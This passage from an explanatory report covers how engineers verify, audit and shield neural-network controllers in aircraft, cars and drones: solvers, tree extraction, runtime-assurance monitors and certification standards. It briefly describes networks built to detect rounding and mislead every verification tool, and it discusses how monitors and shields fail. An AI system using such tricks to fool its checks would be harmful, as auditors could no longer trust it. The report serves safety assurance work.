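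Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of possible states. At each step, they calculate a set that is certain to contain every possible next state but is slightly larger than necessary. The excess compounds, so if each step made the set 10% wider than necessary, after 50 steps it would be about 117 times as wide as necessary and would probably include crashes that cannot happen.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduced this problem by analysing the network and the physics together. They tested their tool on 12 standard tasks. The safety requirement was false in four, and the tool proved it in six of the other eight, taking half a second for a car's adaptive cruise control and 14 minutes for one navigation task. It could not prove or disprove the requirement for a quadrotor or a docking spacecraft, and neither could any of the five other tools they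 tried. The tests modelled the physics in discrete steps, so the proofs do not cover what happens between steps. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that some calculations took more than eight hours, and that the software could crash when the sets of possible states grew too complex.

Engineers can avoid tracking the system through time if they find a quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step until the system settles. They then only have to prove the decrease for a single step. In the 2026 competition, two tools resolved all 80 problems of this kind for a simplified quadrotor, proving 68. But a second network modelled the quadrotor's physics, so someone would still have to show that this network matches the real quadrotor.

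Another gap arises because many solvers treat the controller's arithmetic as exact, when the controller actually rounds numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly. The networks misled every verification tool in the study. A developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but the result matters to an auditor who cannot assume that the developer is honest. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem by running the network on every rounded input instead of modelling its arithmetic.

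Safety is hardest to prove when a policy's input comes from a camera. An engineer can bound a numerical input at "1,500 to 1,800 feet", but nobody knows how to set bounds on pixel values that include every image of a pedestrian and exclude everything else. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, and many show that the label of one particular photograph stays the same if each pixel changes slightly. One set of competition problems covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, but some of those movements are only a hundredth of a millimetre.

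For the taxiing aircraft, researchers trained a second network to draw the runway camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The solver can then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the second network can draw, but not scenes it cannot draw, which might include a wet taxiway or a parked truck.

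Networks that are easier to prove things about can be less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to be provably robust, labelled 84% of its test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of the same images right. Solvers could prove that the robust classifier would keep the correct label for 66% of the images if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255.

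### Have AI tools made proofs cheaper?

AI has made it easier to build a solver. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems, compared with the winner's 3,164, and gave no wrong answers. Bak's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. Bak is an expert who also helped organise the competition and proposed some of its problems, so a newcomer might not have done as well.

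Solvers contain bugs no matter who writes them. In the main track, one established tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers accept the result unless another tool finds a counterexample. They hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check. An auditor would then not need to trust the solver or its author.

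Proofs about hand-written software could benefit even more. In 2009, the team that proved the seL4 operating-system kernel correct reported spending about 20 person-years on the proof for 8,700 lines of C. An AI tool could remove much of this labour by writing the proof, and the auditor wouldn't need to trust the AI if a small, trusted program checked every step. But Vibecheck's success is evidence about the effort needed to build solvers, not the effort needed to prove a complete control system safe. Engineers would still need to model the aircraft or patient and write the requirements, which is where MCAS went wrong.

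### Replacing the network with a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the aircraft more than 50 feet too low?", that ends in an action. The best-known method for turning a learned policy into a tree is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning.
2. Run it, and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
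3. Fit a tree to those records, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Let the tree control the system, which takes it into situations that the network never reached.
5. Record what the network would have done there, add this to the data, and fit a new tree.

Steps 4 and 5 give the tree the practice at recovering from its own mistakes that early learned driving planners lacked.

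On a version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that achieved a perfect score, as the network had. The researchers also proved that a tree for a simpler game never loses, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees lost no reward in these cases, but the tasks were easy and the trees received positions and speeds rather than images. Copying a network can lose performance on other tasks, so *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton and colleagues, 2025) trains the tree directly by trial and error.

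Other researchers extract short programs instead of trees. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues extracted programs to drive a simulated racing car. The programs drove slower laps than a neural network but were better at handling tracks they had not been trained on.

User studies do not give a size at which a tree stops being readable. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered questions about larger trees, tables and rule sets more slowly and less accurately. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues gave 69 people 98 questions about trees. How far down the tree a person had to read to find the answer mattered most, more than the tree's total size.

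This suggests that a tree can be readable for one audit question and unreadable for another. If the 769-node Pong tree were balanced, any single action would follow from about nine tests, few enough for an investigator to explain a past decision. But to find out what the tree would never do, an auditor would have to read all 385 paths, so a solver makes more sense at that size.

### An exact replacement that nobody can read

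Boniol and colleagues replaced the ACAS Xu table with binary decision diagrams, which are like trees with identical branches merged. They numbered the possible values of each input, such as distance or speed, in binary, so that each question in a diagram tests one binary digit. For each previous advisory, the table covers nearly 90 million states, and the diagrams give the same advisory as the table in all of them. Each diagram is 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 for the table it replaces. Part of the saving comes from storing only the winning advisory and not the scores, so the diagrams cannot handle several intruders at once.

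An auditor can check a property of the diagrams exactly, without using a network that approximates the table. Boniol and colleagues did this and found that four of the original ten ACAS Xu properties failed for at least some previous advisories. They concluded that properties proved for the networks can be false for the table itself. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because two of the four properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not store. Boniol and colleagues therefore cannot have tested those two in their original form. The other two failed only for previous advisories that the original properties did not cover. Still, when a requirement and a trusted table disagree, no solver can determine which is wrong.

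The diagrams are almost impossible to understand by reading. As code, they come to about 1.5 million lines of C. An investigator could explain any advisory with at most 30 yes-or-no answers, but an answer such as "the fourth binary digit of the distance is 1" would mean nothing to a pilot. A computer can check the policy easily, however, so an audit that relied on people reading the code would miss most of the benefit.

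Engineers have also proposed keeping the small networks and correcting their mistakes. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a "Safety Net", which stores the correct table entries for regions where a network is unreliable and uses them there instead of the network's output. According to Boniol and colleagues, the Safety Net takes at least 65 megabytes, even with one of the table's inputs fixed. It restores the table's advice without requiring anyone to understand or repair the networks, but the auditor then has to check the stored entries and the mechanism that switches between them and the networks.

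## How does a rule-based shield around a learned policy work?

An auditor who can't read a network or prove enough about it can instead check a smaller component called a shield. The shield examines each action the policy proposes while the system is running, and blocks, changes or replaces the unsafe ones. If the shield can handle every possible proposal, the safety claim depends on the shield, regardless of how the policy chose its action.

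The simplest shields limit single actions. For the altitude network with 65 weights, two lines are enough:

```
rate = min(rate, 500)
rate = max(rate, -500)
```

The command now stays within 500 feet per minute, even if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. Dose caps in insulin pumps and price collars in trading work the same way. But a limit on each action cannot prevent a danger that builds up over several. A descent of 500 feet per minute is harmless at 10,000 feet, but it ends in a crash if it continues from 200 feet. To prevent that, a shield also has to check where each action leads.

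### Switching to a backup

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance, the aviation name for using a monitor and a backup to keep an unverified controller safe. The unverified controller here was the pilot, but the same design works for a neural network.

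Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, and an ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, describes a version of it. It has four parts:

- The primary controller does the main job well, but nobody has fully verified it. This is the learned policy.
- The backup controller only has to keep the system safe. On the F-16 it has a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull.
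- The monitor works out whether the system is about to reach a state that the backup could not handle.
- The decision logic passes on the primary controller's command or replaces it with the backup's.

The switching condition is easy to get wrong because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which no backup can save. The monitor therefore has to keep the car inside its safe set, the states from which the backup can still avoid the danger. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so its safe set is all states in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distance is 40 metres.

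Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second. The car is 42.5 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The car is in the safe set now, but a tenth of a second later it would be 40.5 metres away at 20.2 metres per second and would need 40.8 metres to stop. Even if it then braked fully, it would hit the wall at about 1.8 metres per second. The monitor therefore has to test both the current state and the state the proposed action would lead to. In this case it rejects the proposal and brakes, so a tenth of a second later the car is 40.5 metres from the wall and needs only 38.0 metres to stop.

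The guarantee follows by induction and does not depend on how the policy works. The car starts in the safe set. At each step, the monitor allows the policy's action only if the next state is also in the safe set. Otherwise it applies the backup, which by definition keeps the car in the safe set.

Engineers can write a formula for the safe set of a car approaching a wall, but they usually can't for an aircraft over mountains. Auto GCAS instead projects the path a recovery would follow and starts the recovery when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. In general, such a projection has to end in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as a stationary car or an aircraft circling over clear ground.

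This method can tolerate an unreliable backup if the monitor approves an action only after it has found a complete safe path from the next state. When the backup later fails to find a new path, the system can follow the last approved one to its end. Researchers have used a neural network as the backup in a related design.

Switching too early is also a problem. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

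The decision logic also needs a rule for returning control. If it returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, it may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out equipment and jolts passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

### Allowing only actions that stay safe

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, a computer can build the shield from a safety rule and a model of the surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

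The paper's example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learned policy opens and closes the inlet valve with the goal of saving energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the model includes a one-litre margin at each end.

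The computer treats the problem as a game in which the flows always take the worst values that the model allows. It starts with W₀, the set of states that do not break the rule, and repeatedly shrinks it:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose every possible result is in Wₖ

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states are the safe set. For example:

1. At 98 litres, with the valve obliged to stay open for one more second, the tank could reach 100. The first pass removes this state.
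2. At 96 litres, with two more seconds to go, the tank could reach the state that the first pass removed. The second pass removes this one.
3. At 94 litres with the valve closed, leaving it closed is safe, so this state stays. But opening it could lead to the state at 96 litres, so the shield forbids opening it.

The finished shield never lets the policy open the valve above 93 litres or close it below 4. The game has only 602 states, because the model leaves out everything that doesn't affect the safety rule, including the heater. Making the policy more complicated doesn't make the shield any larger.

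Engineers can place the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice. A shield placed after the policy also works with a frozen policy that was trained without one. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields prevent every violation if the model is correct. They also proved that the shields interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then force a violation.

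If a policy trains behind a shield, it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. The policy's owner then cannot safely remove the shield later. The model of the tank also has to cover everything the tank can do. If a surge in water pressure raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the proof would no longer apply.

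### Allowing a limited risk

A shield that forbids every action with any chance of disaster would keep a car parked, because another driver can always swerve. A probabilistic shield accepts some risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the probability of a later violation if the safest possible policy takes over from there. The sum covers all possible next states. The shield allows the action if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only the least risky one.

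Suppose a delivery robot's next move has a 90% chance of leading to an open path, where V is 1%, and a 10% chance of leading to a narrow gap, where V is 30%. The risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 3.9%, so the shield allows the move if δ is 5%.

This threshold applies to each decision and does not limit the risk of the whole journey. If the robot meets 50 shortcuts, each with an independent 4% chance of a crash, a 5% threshold allows all of them. A robot that takes all 50 has a 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, chance of crashing.

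*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave alone every policy that meets the limit. In a simple example, chance sends a robot down one of two corridors with equal probability, and each corridor contains a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The total risk of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that would take only one of the shortcuts meets the limit, but a policy that would take both always crashes. When the robot proposes the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right corridor. Allowing both shortcuts therefore permits the policy that always crashes, while blocking either one interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

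Engineers therefore have to choose which property to give up. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the policy would have acted safely in the situations that did not arise, so it never blocks an acceptable policy but can exceed the limit. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about those situations and always meets the limit, but in experiments it allowed only the actions that a strict shield would. Heck and colleagues also built shields from records of past decisions, adding permissions one at a time while the total risk stayed within the limit. These shields keep the guarantee and allow more actions, but they can need many records.

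All of these methods need a model of the environment with believable probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) instead trains a second network to estimate the future cost of each action, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. This may be useful during training, but it brings back the auditor's original problem, because the component that is supposed to be checkable is now learned too.

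### Changing the action as little as possible

Switching to a backup replaces the whole action, even when a small correction would be enough. A barrier filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the basic filter in this form:

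choose the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_nom(x)‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + B(x)u] ≥ −αh(x)

The symbols mean:

- x is the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
- u_nom(x) is the action that the policy proposes, and u is the action that the filter sends.
- U is the set of actions that the equipment can carry out.
- h(x) is the barrier function, a number that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it.
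- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, which gives how fast h changes as each part of the state changes.
- f(x) is how the state changes when the action is zero, and B(x) is the effect of the action on that change.
- α is a positive number that sets how quickly h may fall.

The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes over time. Deep inside the safe set h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. If h always falls as fast as the constraint permits, then

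h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

which gets ever closer to zero but never becomes negative.

For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues start with h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the car ahead, v is the following car's speed and τ is the minimum headway in seconds. Suppose τ is 1.5 seconds and α is 0.5 per second. The following car travels at 30 metres per second and the car ahead at a steady 28. If the filter sets the acceleration a directly, h changes at a rate of 28 − 30 − 1.5a, and the constraint becomes

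a ≤ (0.5h − 2) / 1.5

Here is what happens if the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s²:

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration sent to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 10 | 2.00 m/s² | 1.00 m/s² |
| 50 m | 5 | 0.33 m/s² | 0.33 m/s² |
| 48 m | 3 | −0.33 m/s² | −0.33 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 | −1.33 m/s² | −1.33 m/s² |

The car eases off and then brakes gently. With these numbers, the filter first changes the proposal at a gap of 52 metres. If α were 2, it would first intervene at 46.75 metres and then have to correct more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives engineers a single parameter that sets how aggressively the filter intervenes.

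The gap alone would not work as h. Its rate of change is the difference between the two speeds, which the car cannot change instantly by braking. The action therefore would not appear in the constraint, and the filter would have nothing to adjust.

The constraint can also require more than the brakes can deliver. If the car ahead has slowed to 10 metres per second by the time h reaches zero, the formula requires braking at 13.3 m/s², which ordinary tyres can't provide, so the optimisation has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests for where a solution always exists, but only for systems with linear equations. Alternatively, engineers can choose a smaller safe set from which the brakes are always sufficient. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller in case there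 is still no solution.

Real systems also differ from the equations that model them. A robust filter adds a disturbance of limited size to the model and requires the constraint to hold even for the worst such disturbance. If the car ahead might be travelling 1 metre per second slower than the sensor reports, the acceleration limit at a gap of 48 metres changes from −0.33 to −1.00 m/s². The car brakes harder than it usually needs to, but the safety guarantee still holds despite the error.

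### How close may a car follow?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) accounts for the limits of a car's brakes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They turned five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. Other cars can still hit it, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway.

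For following another car, RSS assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may still be accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2bᵣ − v_f² / 2b_f

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the response, bᵣ is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

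Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s².

1. During the response, the rear car travels 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second.
2. It then needs 31² / 2bᵣ metres to stop. That is 120.1 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s², or 80.1 metres at 6 m/s².
3. The front car stops in 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 metres.
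4. The minimum gap is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 metres at 4 m/s², or 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.25 = 39.1 metres at 6 m/s².

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, it stays slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Now suppose a learned policy sets a following distance of 45 metres. If the shield assumes braking at 6 m/s², it does not intervene, because 45 metres is more than its minimum of 39.1 metres. In the worst case, the car would stop about 6 metres behind the one in front.

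If the shield assumes braking of 4 m/s², it stops the policy from closing the gap to 45 metres. When the gap shrinks to 79.1 metres, the shield allows at most 2 m/s² of acceleration for the half-second response, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. This may not take long, because slowing by 1 metre per second reduces the required gap to 71 metres. If the policy closes in again, the shield brakes again. Without a shield, a car following at 45 metres that could brake at only 4 m/s² would hit the stopped car at about 16.5 metres per second, or 59 km/h.

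The policy is the same in both cases, and whether the shield overrides it depends on the assumed braking strength. Assuming stronger brakes allows a shorter gap, but the guarantee then holds only if the following car can brake that hard. If the shield allows 39.1 metres and worn tyres limit the following car's braking to 4 m/s², the worst-case impact is at about 64 km/h. The guarantee also fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. At 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops in 45 metres, and a car following at 39.1 metres hits it at about 42 km/h even with good brakes.

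Engineers could remove the second risk by assuming that the front car might stop instantly, but the minimum gap would grow to 95 metres even with the stronger brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the numbers. Giving regulators that job seems right, because the numbers determine how much risk and delay everyone on the road accepts.

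The proof for this formula covers cars that travel in the same direction and never reverse. RSS has a separate formula for cars driving towards each other, in which both must brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies RSS, also treats the two situations separately and assumes that a car stops before it changes direction.

### What each guarantee depends on

Each of these shields comes with a proof, and each proof has conditions that engineers must check in the real world.

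| | Model | Sensing | Disturbance | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Predicts where the proposed action and the backup lead | The monitor has the true state, or a buffer covers the error | Small enough for the buffer | The backup works, or a path already approved is available |
| Discrete shield | Includes everything that can really happen, with correct probabilities if the shield uses them | Software matches each observation to the right state in the model | Already among the model's possible outcomes | The system starts in the safe set, so a permitted action always exists |
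| Barrier filter | f and B are correct, or their error has a known limit | The measured state is accurate, or its error has a known limit | Within the limit used in the constraint | The equipment can carry out an action that meets the constraint |
| RSS following distance | The front car brakes no harder than b_f | The gap and both speeds are correct | Slopes and road surface do not reduce braking below bᵣ | The brakes respond within ρ |

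Accurate sensing is probably the hardest condition to meet on the road. Suppose the shield assumes good brakes and requires a gap of 39.1 metres, and its sensors report 40 metres when the true gap is 36. The shield does not intervene, and in the worst case the car hits the one in front at about 22 km/h. If the perception software misses the other car, the shield has no gap to check. That software is usually learned too, so even with a shield around the planner, the safety argument still depends on a neural network.

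A shield with bad information can also cause an accident that the policy would have avoided. If an F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added separate monitors to detect failures in the equipment it relies on. When they detect one, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery, and the pilot has to fly without the shield.

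## Does a shield keep the whole system auditable?

Engineers who put a shield around a learned policy hope that an auditor can examine the policy much less closely than the shield. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, 2021) is a published aviation standard for this arrangement. Under it, a drone maker can use an "unassured" function, one without the evidence that aviation normally requires, if assured components around it keep the aircraft safe. The function might be a neural network, or a car part whose source code the drone maker has never seen.

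### What has to surround an unassured function

The assured components are the monitor, backup and switch of the Simplex architecture, plus an input manager that checks the sensor data. ASTM calls the backup a recovery function.

Suppose a learned altitude controller must never take a drone below 1,000 feet. If the drone can descend at 500 feet per minute and the shield takes six seconds to detect a problem and stop the descent, the drone can lose 50 feet in that time. The shield therefore has to act at 1,050 feet or higher. ASTM counts any flight below 1,000 feet as a system failure, whatever the cause.

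*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the revised standard, which they helped to write. The shield must meet the assurance level that the network's job would have required, so if a failure could be catastrophic, every part of the shield has to meet level A. Wherever the network operates, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's recovery manoeuvre needs 300 feet of height, its designers have to develop another one for low altitude or forbid the network to fly there, which would prevent it from landing the drone.

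### Lowering the level of the learned part

Aviation standards already let engineers divide a critical job between dissimilar components and develop each one less rigorously, provided they address causes that could make both fail together. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, treats a shield as a new way of doing this. The network's assurance level can be lowered, but the monitor keeps the highest level that the function requires. The paper cites a project in which a level C monitor supervised two dissimilar level D components.

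Moving a network down to level D would exempt it from the DO-178C objectives that networks cannot meet, because those apply only from level C up. But EASA may not allow this, given its rule against lowering a network's level just because it is a small part of a larger system. Shields will probably be easiest to certify on drones. For some medium-risk drone flights, EASA has proposed only level C for functions whose failure would directly cause a loss of control, so the monitor would need only level C too.

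At the highest safety levels, the shield must be extremely reliable. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous action once every 100 flight hours, and the target is one disaster in a billion hours. The shield may then miss at most one dangerous proposal in 10 million. By the rule of three, testers would need to see it stop 30 million dangerous proposals in a row to show that it meets this limit. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from reading the shield and proving it correct, which is practical only if the shield is simple. The shield can be less reliable if the network proposes fewer dangerous actions, but Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should not replace some confidence in the policy itself.

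### A badly trained network on a taxiway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network of this kind with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers, far too many for an auditor to read.

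The shield estimated the same distance in three other ways:

- The preferred monitor used GPS velocity.
- A conventional vision program looked for the painted line. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate.
- An inertial monitor added up measured accelerations if neither of the others was available. Its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimate off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

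The shield let the aircraft continue normally, slowed it down or stopped it, depending on the estimate. The engineers then deliberately used badly trained networks. One trained only on morning images had to steer at 4 p.m., and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. The shield intervened in both cases.

This is good evidence that a shield can contain a network that fails because of unfamiliar lighting, but Cofer's slides do not give the number of runs or a failure rate. The task also suited a shield unusually well because GPS separately measures the quantity that the network estimates. No comparable instrument can confirm whether a shape beside the road is a child. Cofer asks more generally whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

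*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which a neural network planned how to avoid other aircraft. The shield predicted where the network's plan and a backup planner's plan would lead, and chose between them. Collins again included a deliberately defective network.

### A barrier filter and the military's criteria

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a neural-network controller with a barrier filter could meet MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. It reviews the relevant criteria in sections 14 and 15, which cover system safety and software, and identifies two that the usual methods could not satisfy.

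| Criterion | Problem with the network | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3: evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events | Nobody can check the whole control function | Partly met, for hazards that the filter prevents |
| 15.2.3: plan how to verify every function of the integrated system | Nobody can check the whole control function | Met, if the evidence is sound |

The argument for the filter is that every command from the network passes through it, and it sends only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. To support this, an applicant has to show that the constraints are right, the model of the aircraft is accurate enough, and the filter always finds an answer in time. It must also be possible to satisfy all the constraints at once. If one requires a climb to avoid a hill and another requires a descent to avoid an aircraft, no command can satisfy both.

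The full argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical proofs, simulations and expert reviews. Rowanhill and colleagues worked out what an applicant would have to provide for a generic design rather than a particular aircraft. They ran out of time to analyse sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. That is a large gap for a flight controller, so the study shows that a filter can help with some difficult criteria but does not show that the whole aircraft could pass.

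### What regulators have accepted so far

The US Air Force has flown Auto GCAS on F-16s since 2014, so a military authority has accepted a shield that can take control of an aircraft. But the unverified controller in that case is the pilot, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning. In medicine, the FDA has cleared insulin controllers with dose limits, though it also required evidence about the controllers themselves. Trading is the only one of the four domains in which regulators already rely largely on limits instead of approving the policy.

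Civil aviation is still proposing and testing shields. ASTM expects F3269-21 to give regulators a way to accept functions that are hard to certify, but it is an industry standard and does not bind them. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has demonstrated learned taxiing systems in a project with EASA. The project was meant to establish what regulators should require, and EASA describes such partnerships as a way to explore solutions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that researchers have also put a barrier filter on an experimental F-16. In none of these projects did a civil regulator approve a safety-critical neural network because it had a shield.

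### Objections to relying on a shield

A shield covers only the hazards that someone has written into it. If Boeing's engineers had designed a shield for MCAS, they would probably have based it on the same mistaken estimate of pilots' reactions. Engineers can at least search for hazards systematically. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) uses a method in which engineers consider how each command in a system could cause harm, for example by coming too late or stopping too soon. The paper studies a shielded network that flew in formation with another aircraft, and the safety criteria include a zone to avoid because of jet wash. A shield designed only to prevent collisions could have missed that hazard. The method makes omissions less likely, but it cannot show that the list of hazards is complete.

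A shield that relies on the same perception software as the policy also inherits that software's errors. The best remedy is a separate source of information. For example, aircraft broadcast their positions, but these broadcasts may be wrong or forged. Torens and colleagues describe a monitor that checks a broadcast against a drone's own sensor before the drone manoeuvres automatically in response. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude. If the broadcast places an aircraft 3.0 nautical miles away and the sensor measures 3.4, the broadcast fails the check.

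When no separate source exists, engineers can have the perception software estimate its own uncertainty, so that a monitor can reject doubtful results. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to landing an aircraft by camera. But *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, notes that such estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

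Engineers usually forbid monitors to use learned outputs, which keeps the monitors verifiable but limits what they can detect. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the weak performance of monitors "a major bottleneck" and derive conditions under which a monitor can use learned outputs without losing its guarantee. This could make shields much more capable, but an auditor would have to confirm that the conditions hold.

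Intervening can itself be dangerous, because an aircraft that stops on a runway is in the way of the next one to land. The Collins shield can therefore slow the aircraft first. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network more time to correct its estimate. A shield also adds components that can fail and that attackers can target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller could do the job.

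There may also be no safe backup, because an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait. Torens and colleagues address this by restricting the unassured function instead of replacing it. Their system advises on avoiding other aircraft. If the monitor cannot confirm enough data for full advice, the system allows only vertical or only horizontal manoeuvres, or switches the advice off. This works because a pilot is still flying. A German cargo drone design ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, which is acceptable only because the drone flies over unpopulated land. A pilotless air taxi would need a conventional autopilot that could land safely from anywhere the network might take the aircraft.

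Finally, actions that are harmless individually can add up to harm, as when trading algorithms keep spreads wide with orders that each pass every check. Suppose a shield caps an insulin pump at 0.2 units every five minutes. A faulty policy that always doses at the cap delivers 19.2 units in eight hours, more than some people need in a day. Engineers can add a limit on the total over several hours, and Torens and colleagues write their monitors in a language with operators for adding up values over time. A shield based on a safe set also handles accumulation, but only of quantities in its model.

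### What outsiders can check at Waymo and NVIDIA

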